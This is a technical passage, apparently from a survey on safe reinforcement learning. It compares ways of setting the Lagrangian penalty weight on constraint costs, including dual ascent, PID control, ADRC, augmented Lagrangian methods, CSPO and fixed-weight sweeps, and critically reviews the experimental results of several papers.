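Under dual ascent, the weight rises whenever the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast. The weight therefore peaks when the cost gets back down to the limit. The penalty is then strongest when the agent no longer needs correcting, so the cost keeps dropping below the limit and the weight starts to fall. The weight is lowest when the cost climbs back through the limit. In a regular oscillation, the weight peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. Stooke and colleagues found this lag when they trained a simulated four-legged robot under a cost limit of 200, and they note that it is typical of badly tuned integral controllers.

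The two-action example shows where the oscillation comes from. Earlier, the learner jumped straight to the best policy at each weight. Suppose it instead changes $p$, the probability of the costly action, gradually, at a rate equal to the slope of the penalised objective. Writing $K_I$ for the weight's learning rate, and making the steps very small, gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 0.6 - \lambda, \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = K_I\,(p - 0.25), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d^2p}{dt^2} = -K_I\,(p - 0.25).$$

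This is the equation of a ball on a spring with no friction. If $p$ starts at 0.45 and the weight starts at its correct value of 0.6, $p$ swings between 0.05 and 0.45 forever.

Most real problems have some damping, because reward and cost are curved functions of the policy's parameters rather than linear ones, as they are here. Platt and Barr proved in 1988 that the cost settles at the limit if this damping acts in every direction, though it may oscillate for a long time first. Stooke and colleagues build on that analysis.

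### Proportional, integral and derivative terms

A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller also responds to the current error and to its rate of change. With $\Delta_k = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ for the violation in epoch $k$, the rule is

$$I_k = \max(0,\ I_{k-1} + \Delta_k),$$

$$\lambda_k = \max\Big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D \max\big(0,\ J_C(\pi_k) - J_C(\pi_{k-1})\big)\Big).$$

Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives dual ascent again.

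The proportional term, $K_P\Delta_k$, raises the weight as soon as a violation appears and removes the increase as soon as the violation ends. In the gradual version of the two-action example, it adds a friction term, $-K_P\,dp/dt$, to the right-hand side of the spring equation. With $K_I = 0.01$ and $K_P = 0.1$, each swing is less than 3% as large as the one before. Raising $K_P$ to 0.2 makes the cost converge to 0.25 without overshooting. Stooke and colleagues derive the same effect for general objectives, with the friction acting in the direction in which the cost changes.

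The derivative term raises the weight while the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit. In the example, it divides the speed of any rise by $1 + K_D$, which makes the first overshoot smaller but adds no damping. The term is zero while the cost is falling, so it never slows an improvement.

The integral term is still necessary because the other two terms are zero once the cost settles at the limit, and only the accumulated past violations can then keep the weight at its correct value. PID control therefore has both a slow and a fast component, which partly resolves the disagreement over whether the weight should change more slowly or more quickly than the policy.

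PID control does not stop every oscillation. The learner that jumps between "always A" and "always B" would keep jumping, because no weight makes it prefer the right mixture. PID control assumes that the policy responds to the weight gradually and with some delay. Neural networks trained by gradient steps generally do, but nobody has proved that the method converges for them, and Stooke and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of the gains to later work.

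A fast-changing weight also requires changes to the learner. Stooke and colleagues divide the penalised objective by $1 + \lambda$ so that a sudden increase in the weight doesn't cause a huge policy update. They estimate future reward and future cost separately, because a single estimate of the penalised reward would be out of date whenever the weight changed. Since cost estimates are noisy, they smooth the proportional and derivative terms over many epochs and measure the change in cost over 15 updates instead of one. The designer has five new settings to choose: two gains, two smoothing factors and the 15-update delay.

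### Tests on simulated robots

Stooke and colleagues tested the method on four Safety Gym tasks, with robots ranging from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. They trained the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. They tried a wide range of values of $K_I$, each with $K_P$ at 0, 0.25 and 1, and averaged four runs per setting. They mainly measured the sum of all violations over training, which is the strong regret of the previous section.

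Proportional control reduced this sum on all four tasks when $K_I$ was below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. On the harder of two goal-reaching tasks, with a limit of 50, proportional control reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise while returns stayed fairly high.

A designer could also suppress the oscillations by making dual ascent itself faster, but this can interfere with learning the task. In runs of 40 million steps on a button-pressing task, dual ascent with $K_I = 0.1$ controlled the cost well, but the weight swung between its extremes and the agent ended with lower returns. With $K_I = 0.001$ and a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady and the agent could keep learning the task in every epoch.

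The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in a separate test. Stooke and colleagues also raised the cost limit after 5 million steps, from 10 to 35 on one task and from 50 to 100 on another. With derivative control, the cost rose gradually towards the new limit and overshot it less, which would give a human supervisor more time to intervene.

Later papers that used PID control as a baseline give a more mixed picture. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, ran it on nine tasks with a limit of 25 and five random seeds. Six of their results, averaged over the last 100 epochs, were:

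| Task | Return, dual ascent | Cost, dual ascent | Return, PID | Cost, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 21.8 | 22.0 | 6.4 | 25.1 |
| CarGoal | 27.7 | 26.8 | 6.2 | 24.6 |
| PointButton | 9.1 | 24.1 | 1.4 | 24.0 |
| Ant | 3,134 | 24.3 | 3,190 | 25.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841 | 24.6 | 2,798 | 24.2 |
| Hopper | 607 | 22.6 | 1,579 | 21.4 |

The first three are navigation tasks, and PID control did very badly on them. The other three reward a robot for running without exceeding a speed limit, and on those it matched or beat dual ascent. PID control kept the cost close to its limit on all six tasks, so its problem on the navigation tasks was low reward. Gains that do not suit those tasks could explain this, and that would be a drawback in a method with so many settings.

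*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reproduces results that are more favourable to PID control. They cover six tasks at three levels of difficulty in HASARD, a benchmark in which the agent sees first-person images. PID control earned more reward than dual ascent in all 18 settings. It exceeded the cost limit in nine of them, never by more than 5%, while dual ascent exceeded it in 15.

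### The scale of rewards and costs

The right gains depend on the units of the reward. If a designer multiplies every reward in the two-action example by 10, the best policy stays the same, but the correct weight rises from 0.6 to 6. Dual ascent with a learning rate of 0.2 then takes 40 epochs of unsafe behaviour to reach that weight, instead of four. To restore the original training dynamics, the designer would have to multiply the learning rate and every other controller gain by 10. The same problem can arise within one run, because the relative size of rewards and costs changes as the agent improves.

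Stooke and colleagues address this by rescaling the cost gradient, the direction in which the policy's parameters would have to move to raise the cost fastest. They update the policy along

$$(1-u)\,\nabla J_R - u\,\beta\,\nabla J_C, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lVert \nabla J_R \rVert}{\lVert \nabla J_C \rVert}.$$

A weight of 1 now means that reward and cost influence the policy equally, whatever their units. This is also roughly the right weight. If the best policy lies on the limit, the reward and cost gradients there point the same way, and the ordinary penalty weight is the ratio of their lengths. Dividing by that ratio gives 1, so 1 is an obvious starting value.

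They tested this by multiplying rewards by 0.1 and by 10. Without rescaling, training dynamics differed dramatically, and with the larger rewards the weight had not converged when training ended. With rescaling, costs and returns followed nearly the same course across the hundredfold range. An alternative that measured how far each objective would change the policy's behaviour, instead of its parameters, also worked but gave less uniform results. Neither method requires a new gain, although the ratio needs smoothing.

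### Limiting the build-up of past violations

If an agent violates the limit badly early in training, the integral term accumulates those violations and keeps the weight too high long after the agent has become safe. Control engineers call this integral windup, and extra gains do not remove it.

*Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) requires the probability of staying safe throughout an episode to be at least $1-\delta$, for example 99.9%. Under this constraint, the integral can rise much faster than it can fall. An epoch in which the agent is safe 90% of the time adds 0.099, while a perfectly safe epoch subtracts only 0.001, so the agent needs 99 perfect epochs to undo the increase. Expected-cost limits have the same asymmetry because a cost cannot fall below zero. When the limit is zero, dual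 ascent can never lower the weight.

Their remedy is to slow or stop the integral during large violations. With $\Delta_k$ now the shortfall in the probability of safety, they use

$$I_k = \max(0,\ I_{k-1} + K_S\,\Delta_k), \qquad K_S = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \Delta_k > \varepsilon_1 \\ b & \text{if } \varepsilon_2 < \Delta_k \le \varepsilon_1 \\ 1 & \text{if } \Delta_k \le \varepsilon_2 \end{cases}$$

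where $b$ is between 0 and 1. The weight is then $\max(0, K_P\Delta_k + K_I I_k)$. The proportional term deals with large violations by itself, and the integral makes the fine adjustments afterwards. This adds three settings to proportional-integral control, and the two thresholds are hard to choose without some idea of how unsafe the agent will be. If the proportional gain is too weak to bring the violation below $\varepsilon_1$, the integral stays switched off and cannot help.

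Peng and colleagues report less oscillation and less excessive caution in a car-following simulation, with a large benefit at strict safety levels such as 99.9%. They also got a real wheeled robot to avoid an unpredictably moving obstacle. But their method assumes much more than PID control does, because it needs a model of how the environment responds to actions, including the model's own uncertainty, to compute how a change in the policy alters the probability of staying safe. They credit the gradients computed from this model with making learning at least five times as fast as with a popular model-free method, so the separated integral accounts for only part of the improvement.

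### Estimating and cancelling disturbances

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, object that PID gains that work on one task often fail on another. They borrow active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), an engineering method that lumps everything unknown about a system into one disturbance, estimates it from recent measurements, and cancels it. Their model of training is

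$$\frac{d^2 J_C}{dt^2} = f(t) - \lambda(t),$$

where $f$ covers policy changes, sampling noise and everything else that moves the cost. If $\hat f$ is the running estimate of $f$, the weight is

$$\lambda = k_p\,(J_C - r) + k_d\left(\frac{dJ_C}{dt} - \frac{dr}{dt}\right) + \hat f - \frac{d^2r}{dt^2}.$$

The target $r(t)$ starts at the policy's initial cost and gradually decreases to the limit $d$ at a speed set by a constant $c_r$. Early in training, a policy can therefore exceed $d$ without exceeding the target, and the controller has no sudden large error to correct.

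Substituting the formula for $\hat f$ turns this back into a PID rule with linked gains. The proportional gain is $k_p + \omega k_d$, the integral gain is $\omega k_p$ and the derivative gain is $k_d + \omega$, where $\omega$ is the speed at which the estimate adapts. The new elements are the moving target and a rule that sets $\omega$ automatically. Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound on $\omega$ that guarantees stability in their model.

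The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model, which the paper describes as a local abstraction. In the model, one unit of weight always has the same effect on the cost, but in real training the effect depends on the task and the policy's current parameters. The bound on $\omega$ also depends on how sharply $f$ can react to the cost, which nobody knows in advance. The paper estimates this from the largest ratio of changes in the cost's acceleration to changes in the cost. Two nearly equal successive costs could make this ratio very large, and because the rule keeps the maximum, the gain would never decrease afterwards. The designer still sets $k_p$, $k_d$ and $c_r$ by hand, and the implementation keeps the smoothing and delay settings of PID control.

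The abstract reports reductions of up to 74% in the number of violations, 89% in their size and 67% in average cost, compared with existing methods. These figures match a single row of a sensitivity test, in which PPO was trained on a simulated racing car with $k_p$ set to 0.01 instead of the default 0.1. The same three raw numbers appear in an appendix table for a different algorithm and task, so at least one of the tables contains an error.

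The main experiments, with default settings and five seeds, show a smaller but still substantial gain. On the racing-car task with PPO, the share of training episodes over the cost limit of 25 fell from 72% under PID control to 47%. The average cost fell from 49 to 30, which is still above the limit.

The choice of learner makes a large difference. With DDPG and TD3, two algorithms that reuse stored experience, the improvements on the same task were only two to four percentage points. When the racing car had to press buttons, 85% of episodes under ADRC with DDPG exceeded the limit, against 88% under PID control and 76% under dual ascent. Sometimes the agent also earned less reward because it was safer than the limit required. With TRPO, a relative of PPO, a hopping robot's average reward fell from 1,448 under PID control to 1,081 under ADRC, while its cost dropped to 12, less than half the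 limit.

Zhang and colleagues also removed each new element in turn. On the racing-car task with PPO, 54% of episodes exceeded the limit with one reduced version and 65% with the other, compared with 33% with the full method in that test and 79% with PID control. Both elements seem to help, but two tables in the paper are inconsistent about which reduced version had which score.

### Quadratic penalties

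Augmented Lagrangian methods get a fast response by adding a quadratic penalty on violations to the objective. The previous section showed how this lets the two-action learner settle on the right mixture. For a neural network that learns by small gradient steps, the effect is more familiar. With a penalty coefficient $\rho$, the first step on each batch is the same as under an ordinary penalty with weight

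$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \rho\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big).$$

This is proportional-integral control with $K_P = \rho$. The quadratic penalty and the PID method have the same gradient, so both must contain the same curvature term, which is inside $\lambda$ in the PID version. Stooke and colleagues treat this term as an extra one in the quadratic penalty, and argue that it is a disadvantage because it could reduce friction instead of adding it. The methods differ when the learner takes many steps on one batch of data, because the quadratic penalty weakens as the estimated violation shrinks, while a PID weight stays fixed until the next batch.

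*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a harder problem, in which the agent must be safe starting from every state, not just on average. Each state then needs its own penalty weight, which a neural network supplies. Plain dual ascent works badly here because changing the network's parameters affects many states at once. Raising the weight inside an obstacle may also raise it on safe ground nearby, and later training may erase a weight that the agent still needs.

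They first calculate what the weight in each state should become,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x) = \max\big(0,\ \lambda(x) + \rho\,F(x)\big),$$

where $F(x)$ is the expected future cost from state $x$. They then train the network to reproduce these targets by ordinary regression. The coefficient $\rho$ grows by 1% whenever a measure of total violation exceeds $1/\rho$, up to a maximum of 5.

On eight simulated robot tasks with five seeds each, this gave the best overall combination of return and cost among the methods tested. A version that kept the quadratic penalty but updated the network by dual ascent oscillated more, so the regression step itself helps. The learned weights also made physical sense, since they rose around obstacles at higher speeds, when the agent would need more room to brake.

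The convergence proof assumes that return is a concave function of the policy and future cost a convex one, that the learner finds the exact optimum at every update, and that the network fits its targets perfectly. None of these assumptions generally holds in deep reinforcement learning. The method also adds settings, including the growth rate and maximum of $\rho$, the number of policy updates between weight updates, and the number of regression steps. The experiments allow a future cost of 0.1 instead of zero to avoid excessive caution. The paper criticises PID control for its extra settings and lack of guarantees, but its own method has at least as many settings, and its guarantees rest on conditions that the method does not meet.

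Belouadah and colleagues instead criticize quadratic penalties for using a single coefficient $\rho$, which ignores how steeply the cost changes with the policy's parameters. Suppose the cost is 10 above the limit. If its gradient has length 1, the parameters must move about 10 units to remove the violation, and if the gradient has length 10, they must move only about 1 unit. A fixed quadratic penalty pushes in proportion to the violation times the length of the gradient, so it pushes ten times as hard in the second case, even though the parameters need to move only a tenth as far. Training is therefore prone to overshoot when the gradient is large and to correct violations slowly when it is small.

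Their method, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), divides the extra penalty by the squared length of the gradient:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\ J_C(\pi) - d)}{\lVert \nabla J_C(\pi) \rVert^2 + \epsilon}.$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. To a first approximation, the extra term adds a fraction $\alpha$ of the shortest move back to the limit. It is zero when the policy is within the limit, so it does not change which policies solve the original problem. Dual ascent adjusts $\lambda$ as before.

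The main new setting is $\alpha$, which lies between 0 and 1. Belouadah and colleagues used 0.85 for running robots, whose violations tend to be sudden and large, and 0.3 for navigation. They also offer a rule that automatically sets $\alpha$ to the violation divided by the limit, capped at 1. CSPO assumes the learner can estimate the cost gradient well, which Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful when costs are rare or jump suddenly. The implementation clips and smooths the scaling factor for stability.

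CSPO stayed within the limit on all nine tasks and had the best return of any method that did so on the four navigation tasks. Its advantage over APPO, an earlier method with a fixed quadratic penalty, was often small. On PointGoal the returns were 23.8 and 23.1, with overlapping confidence intervals, while on Ant the gap was clearer, at 3,232 against 2,961. On HalfCheetah, PID control had a higher return than CSPO, 2,798 against 2,008, and also stayed within the limit. CSPO recovered from violations more slowly where the cost was steep, as one would expect from a gentler correction. A simulated humanoid took about six epochs to recover where the cost was steep and just over two where it was flat.

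### Penalising before the limit is crossed

The extra penalty in CSPO is zero until a violation occurs. An older method acts earlier by adding a logarithmic barrier to the objective, a penalty that grows without bound as the cost approaches the limit. Stooke and colleagues object that this yields suboptimal policies, needs careful tuning and usually assumes that the policy is already within the limit, which is often not true of a randomly initialised agent.

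Structural Dual Adaptation, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, has no such requirement. They start from the observation that if the policy is held fixed, the weight that minimises the penalised objective is zero whenever the cost is below the limit and as large as possible whenever it is above. Dual ascent takes small steps towards these extremes. They replace it with a smoother calculation, choosing the weight between 0 and $\lambda_{\max}$ that minimises

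$$\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{(R - \lambda C)/\tau}\big] + \lambda\,\big(d - J_C(\pi)\big) + \frac{\lambda^2}{2\beta},$$

where $R$ and $C$ are the return and total cost of a single episode and $\beta$ is now a constant that controls how strongly the weight reacts. A simple numerical search solves this for each batch, so the weight has no learning rate.

The first term gives more influence to episodes with high returns. As a result, the weight becomes positive when

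$$J_C(\pi) + m > d,$$

where $m$ is the average cost of the batch with high-return episodes counted more heavily. If all episodes cost the same, $m$ equals $J_C$ and the penalty starts at half the limit. With a limit of 25 and the default $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is then 0 at a cost of 12.5, 1.5 at a cost of 20 and 2.5 at the limit itself. If the most rewarding episodes are also the most costly ones, the penalty starts earlier still. That is sensible, because those are the episodes that the learner is about to imitate.

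The constant $\tau$ determines how unequally episodes influence $m$. At the default of 1, an episode whose return is 10 higher than another's counts about 22,000 times as much. When returns vary that widely, $m$ is practically the cost of the highest-return episode in the batch, which is a noisy basis for a penalty.

Unlike dual ascent, this rule has no memory, so the cost can settle away from the limit, as with any controller that lacks an integral term. If all episodes cost the same, the cost settles at $(d + \lambda/\beta)/2$, where $\lambda$ is the weight the task needs to hold it there. With the defaults and a limit of 25, a task that needs a weight of 0.5 would settle at a cost of 15, and one that needs a weight of 5 would settle at 37.5. Yu and colleagues show that the right choice of $\beta$ makes the method exact, but calculating it requires the correct weight, which the designer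 is trying to find. They also prove convergence for policies stored as tables, provided that the policy and the weight do not react too strongly to each other. Their neural-network results are only experimental.

With this method, a four-legged robot exceeded its cost limit of 25 in 6.7% of logged updates over the whole of training, compared with 38.7% under dual ascent. For a walking robot, the figures were 13.0% and 41.7%. The four-legged robot's final reward was almost the same under both methods. On HASARD, this was the only method tested whose average cost met the limit in all 18 settings, though the figures for the other methods came from archived runs. The weight was much less steady than under dual ascent, changing more than ten times as far per update on the four-legged robot, so the weight evidently doesn't have to be steady to keep the cost steady.

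Starting the penalty early could explain all of this, since any method with a target below the limit will exceed the limit less often. Yu and colleagues checked by testing a version that applied the penalty once $m$ exceeded half the limit, regardless of the policy's actual average cost. They gave this version a $\beta$ of 0.2 instead of 0.1 so that, when all episodes cost the same, it starts penalising at the same cost as the full method and reacts equally strongly. On the four-legged robot, this version exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates and earned slightly less reward than the full method. On a swimming robot, it exceeded the limit in 74.1% of updates, against 27.1% for the full method. The improvement therefore seems to come from including the current average cost in the calculation. The designer chooses three settings, $\tau$, $\beta$ and $\lambda_{\max}$.

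## Does an adjusted weight beat a fixed one?

Most of the experiments so far compare one adjusted weight with another. A designer could instead train an agent at each of several fixed weights and keep the best. An adjusted weight could beat this approach in two ways. It could reach a better value than the designer picked, which would make adjustment a way to find a good weight with fewer training runs. Or changing the weight during training could itself help, for example because a low weight at the start lets the agent learn the task before the penalty dominates. Telling these apart requires a comparison with a fixed weight of about the right size, which few experiments include.

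### The curve that fixed weights trace

Spoor and colleagues compared adjusted and fixed weights on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a later collection of robot simulations in the style of Safety Gym. In four tasks, a simple robot on a flat surface circles, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes an object while avoiding hazards. In the other four, legged robots run as fast as they can under a speed limit. For each task, they tried 25 fixed weights from 0.1 to 10, each about a fifth larger than the one before, and trained ten agents per weight with different random seeds.

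Each weight gives one point, the return and cost at the end of training. Together the points estimate the Pareto frontier, the set of policies that no other policy beats on both return and cost. This is the curve of best achievable return against cost from the two-action example, now measured on neural networks.

The slope of the frontier is the extra return gained by permitting one more unit of cost. Spoor and colleagues call a limit restrictive where the frontier is steep, because tightening the limit slightly loses a lot of return. On the circling task, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond. On the button task, the slope hardly changes. The hopping robot's frontier is steep below 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. A limit of 25, which many of the experiments above used, is therefore restrictive on only some tasks. Spoor and colleagues recommend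 testing every method at two or three limits per task, such as 15 and 40 for reaching goals.

They also call the running tasks more restrictive than the navigation tasks because the running curves are generally steeper. This comparison is weaker because running returns are in the thousands and navigation returns are below 50, and they acknowledge that this difference in scale can explain the steeper slopes. Slopes are more useful for comparing two limits on the same task. A steep slope also doesn't mean the task is hard to learn.

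### Sixteen settings

Spoor and colleagues then set two cost limits for each task, 10 and 25 for navigation, and 25 and 400 for running. They used the sweep to pick the fixed weight at which the smoothed cost curve crossed each limit. They trained ten agents with that weight, ten with dual ascent and ten with PID control. The best method in a setting is the one with the highest average return among those whose average cost is within the limit.

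By that standard dual ascent was best in seven of the 16 settings, PID control in six and the fixed weight in two. In the remaining setting no method met the limit. Three of the settings, with standard deviations across seeds, were:

| Task and limit | Measure | Fixed weight | Dual ascent | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal, 25 | Return | 23.8 ± 0.9 | 22.8 ± 1.9 | 24.7 ± 0.7 |
| | Cost | 25.5 ± 1.8 | 25.5 ± 0.6 | 30.8 ± 2.0 |
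| Walker2d, 25 | Return | 2,669 ± 61 | 3,128 ± 77 | 3,132 ± 82 |
| | Cost | 3.0 ± 3.8 | 22.6 ± 5.6 | 29.8 ± 12.7 |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | Return | 4,089 ± 1,972 | 2,940 ± 534 | 3,366 ± 819 |
| | Cost | 284 ± 428 | 315 ± 191 | 387 ± 62 |

Dual ascent beat the fixed weight on Walker2d but lost to it on HalfCheetah. Neither won on PointGoal, where both missed the limit, though only by about half a unit.

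The ranking also changed with the limit. Dual ascent was best in five of the eight settings with the tighter limit, and PID control was best in four of the eight with the looser one. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best and that testing at a single limit can be misleading.

The fixed weight did worse mainly because it produced the wrong cost. It exceeded the limit in seven settings. On the four running tasks with a limit of 25, its average costs were only 0.5 to 6.3, so the agents gave up return that the limit would have allowed. Dual ascent exceeded the limit in only four settings, and never by more than three units. One would expect this, because dual ascent keeps adjusting the weight by comparing the cost with the limit, while nothing corrects a fixed weight that starts out slightly wrong.

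This advantage comes from finding the right weight. If changing the weight during training also produced better policies, the adjusted runs should lie above the curve that the fixed weights trace. Spoor and colleagues made this comparison and found that all three methods came close to the curve, even where they missed the cost limit. The clearest case is PointGoal, where the fixed weight and dual ascent ended at almost exactly the same cost. The fixed weight earned one unit more return, which is within the variation between seeds.

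### How far to trust the count

The count of seven, six and two depends on many close results. On the button task with a cost limit of 25, PID control won with a cost of 24.9 ± 8.4. Dual ascent had a slightly higher return but failed because its cost was 26.7 ± 2.3. With ten seeds, PID control's average cost is uncertain by about 2.7 either way, so its true average may be above the limit.

The fixed weight's win on HalfCheetah is even more doubtful. Costs can't be negative, so ten runs with an average of 284 and a standard deviation of 428 must include at least one run above 850, more than twice the limit. At least one agent was therefore unsafe, even though the average was safe. This resembles the two-action example, where a fixed weight near the correct value could leave a learner at either extreme. Averaging over seeds can hide such extremes, because a mixture of very safe and very unsafe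 runs can have the same average as a set of moderate ones.

The choice of fixed weight was imprecise too. Spoor and colleagues chose it from a smoothed average of noisy runs. In one case on the button task, the fixed weight gave a cost of 14 instead of 25, which they attribute to the smoothing. A second, finer sweep around the first estimate would have given a stronger baseline for judging the adjusted weights.

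PID control was also at a disadvantage because its gains were so low. Spoor and colleagues tested one setting, with proportional and integral gains of 0.0001 and no derivative term, which they describe as the most common choice in practice. On PointGoal with a limit of 10, PID control ended at a cost of 27.5. At a steady 17.5 over the limit, the integral term would take about 570 of the run's 1,750 epochs to raise the weight by 1, and the proportional term would add less than 0.002. Dual ascent had a learning rate of 0.035, which is 350 times the integral gain. The PID control in this study was therefore close to a very slow version of dual ascent, without the quick response that Stooke and colleagues designed PID control to have.

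Even the fixed weight varied in units of reward, because every run used the gradient rescaling from the previous section. The penalty in those units was $\lambda\beta$, and the program updated the ratio $\beta$ throughout training. With exact gradients, the reward gradient and the rescaled cost gradient would cancel everywhere on a smooth frontier at $\lambda = 1$, so the weight would not push the policy towards any particular cost. At any other value, one gradient would always be stronger, and the policy would drift towards an end of the curve. The effect can't have been that extreme in practice, because real gradient estimates are noisy and the measured costs did change gradually with the weight. But it may partly explain why the results varied so much between seeds.

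All the main experiments used PPO as the inner learner. In a preliminary test on the circling task, Spoor and colleagues also tried SAC, an algorithm that reuses stored experience, with 15 weights and five seeds. SAC's curve had a different shape and showed a worse trade-off between return and cost, so the best weights for PPO may not suit other learners.

### The price of a sweep

The study took 2,480 training runs, 2,000 of them for the sweeps, and about 57,000 core-hours of processor time, or roughly 23 per run. At that rate, trying 25 weights once each on a single task takes about 575 core-hours, while one run with an adjusted weight takes about 23. Spoor and colleagues ran each weight ten times, which brings the sweep to about 5,750 core-hours.

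The sweep does cover every limit at once, and it shows how much return the designer would give up for a stricter limit. Adjusted weights need a new run for each limit, and their own learning rates or gains may need tuning as well. But if the limit is already settled, a method that gets close to it in one run needs much less training, even if its final policy is no better. A sweep is also a poor choice for a robot that learns in the real world, because many of the 25 agents would train with a penalty that is too low.

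### When the style of adjustment hardly matters

In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of adjusting the weight, PID control and dual ascent, on a robot arm and two navigation tasks. The comparison was part of their evaluation of a different method, which shows the agent how much of its safety allowance remains in the current episode. PID control made training somewhat steadier, but even after considerable tuning they saw no significant difference in performance. If adjusting the weight were valuable in itself, one might expect a better way of adjusting it to give better policies.

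Two of the three tasks could hardly have shown an advantage for an adjusted weight, because Sootla and colleagues set the limit at about the average cost of an agent trained with no penalty. On the first navigation task, the limit was 20 and the unpenalised agent's cost was 16.2. That agent already met the limit, so the correct weight was zero, and any sensible rule should end up near it.

The arm is more informative, because the unpenalised agent's cost of 18.2 exceeded the limit of 10. The average cost was 5.7 under PID control and 6.4 under dual ascent, with almost identical task scores. One episode in a hundred cost more than 10.9 under PID control, compared with 14.9 under dual ascent. PID control was therefore modestly safer, though Sootla and colleagues caution that none of the penalty-weight methods converged on this task.

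*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of safe learning algorithms, reports that an "adaptive multiplier" gave steadier rewards but higher costs on some robots. The term there means a network that sets a separate weight for each state, like the one in the previous section. *GUARD* compares this network with a single weight that also changes during training, so the result has no bearing on whether an adjusted weight beats a fixed one.

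### Fixed weights of about the right size

A study of a simulated nuclear power plant comes closer to isolating the effect of changing the weight during training. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to match the plant's output to changing demand while keeping two coolant temperatures within bounds. Each temperature had its own penalty weight, which started at zero and rose whenever the agent violated that temperature's constraint. The weights could never fall, a rule Sun and colleagues chose to avoid oscillations. This amounts to a schedule that stops tightening once the agent behaves safely.

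They compared it with five fixed weights:

| Weight | Combined score (higher is better) | Share of time in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | −252 | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | −1,600 | 37% |
| 0.2 | −746 | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | −262 | 0.39% |
| 0.4 | −258 | 0.33% |
| 0.5 | −273 | 0.49% |

Sun and colleagues call the learned weight distinctly superior. That is true against fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.2, but the gap is small against 0.4 and 0.5, which are close to the values the learned weights reached. In an episode of 2,250 steps, the violation rates correspond to about three steps with the learned weight and about seven with a fixed weight of 0.4.

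The remaining gap could come from starting without a penalty, which would be a real benefit of adjusting the weight during training. It could also come from having a separate weight for each temperature, since the fixed versions appear to use the same value for both. Or it could be chance, because the comparison gives only one figure for each setting and no measure of variation between training runs. Repeated training runs with a different fixed weight for each temperature, set to the learned values, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

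### The same network with two kinds of weight

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, removed one source of variation by testing fixed and adjusted penalty weights on the same trained networks. Their agents are in-context learners, which first train on records of another agent exploring and solving many tasks. On a new task, an agent's parameters are frozen, and it improves only by taking its growing history as input.

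The penalty acts directly on the choice of action. If the network would pick action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ and predicts an immediate cost $\hat c(a)$, the agent picks it with probability proportional to

$$\pi(a)\,e^{-\lambda \hat c(a)}.$$

The weight starts at zero and changes by dual ascent after every episode. For comparison, Kwon and colleagues chose a fixed weight for each environment on the training tasks, looking for the fewest violations without a clear loss of return. The averages over three training seeds were:

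| Environment | Adjusted weight at its peak, relative to fixed | Cost, fixed | Cost, adjusted | Return, fixed | Return, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | similar | 3.47 | 3.45 | 0.831 | 0.832 |
| PointGoal | larger | 10.17 | 9.69 | 0.150 | 0.164 |
| CarGoal | larger | 13.29 | 11.80 | 0.484 | 0.461 |
| HalfCheetah | larger | 3.94 | 3.59 | 220.8 | 218.5 |
| Ant | smaller | 3.49 | 4.08 | 274.4 | 286.4 |

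The adjusted weight had lower cost than the fixed weight in four of the five environments, but the size of the penalty could explain nearly all of this. Cost was lower where the adjusted weight was larger than the fixed one and higher where it was smaller. In DarkRoom, a grid with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles, the two weights were similar in size and gave similar results. PointGoal fits this explanation less well because return rose there as cost fell, but agents reached the goal so rarely that Kwon and colleagues attach little importance to small differences.

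DarkRoom offers one hint that adjusting the weight helps. Average costs were the same, but with an adjusted weight the agent exceeded the limit in 18% of episodes instead of 19%, and the average excess fell from 0.46 to 0.39. The limit in these tests varied between deployments, from 1 to 15 in DarkRoom. An adjusted weight can rise when the limit is strict and stay low when it is loose, while a fixed weight is the same for every limit. If this explains the advantage, it depends on the limit changing, and in an ordinary training run the limit is constant. The experiment also can't show whether a changing weight helps an agent to train, because these networks had finished training before the weight began to change.

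Adjusting the weight can also do harm, because a rule that responds to measurements also responds to their errors. *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization* (2025) gives an example from outside reinforcement learning, where the task is to find the best input to a function that can only be evaluated by trial. On two test problems with four seeds each, a fixed weight did as well as or better than one that rose when few of the latest candidates met the constraints. The paper attributes this to noisy early estimates of how many candidates met them. Cost estimates in reinforcement learning are also noisy, especially when violations are rare.

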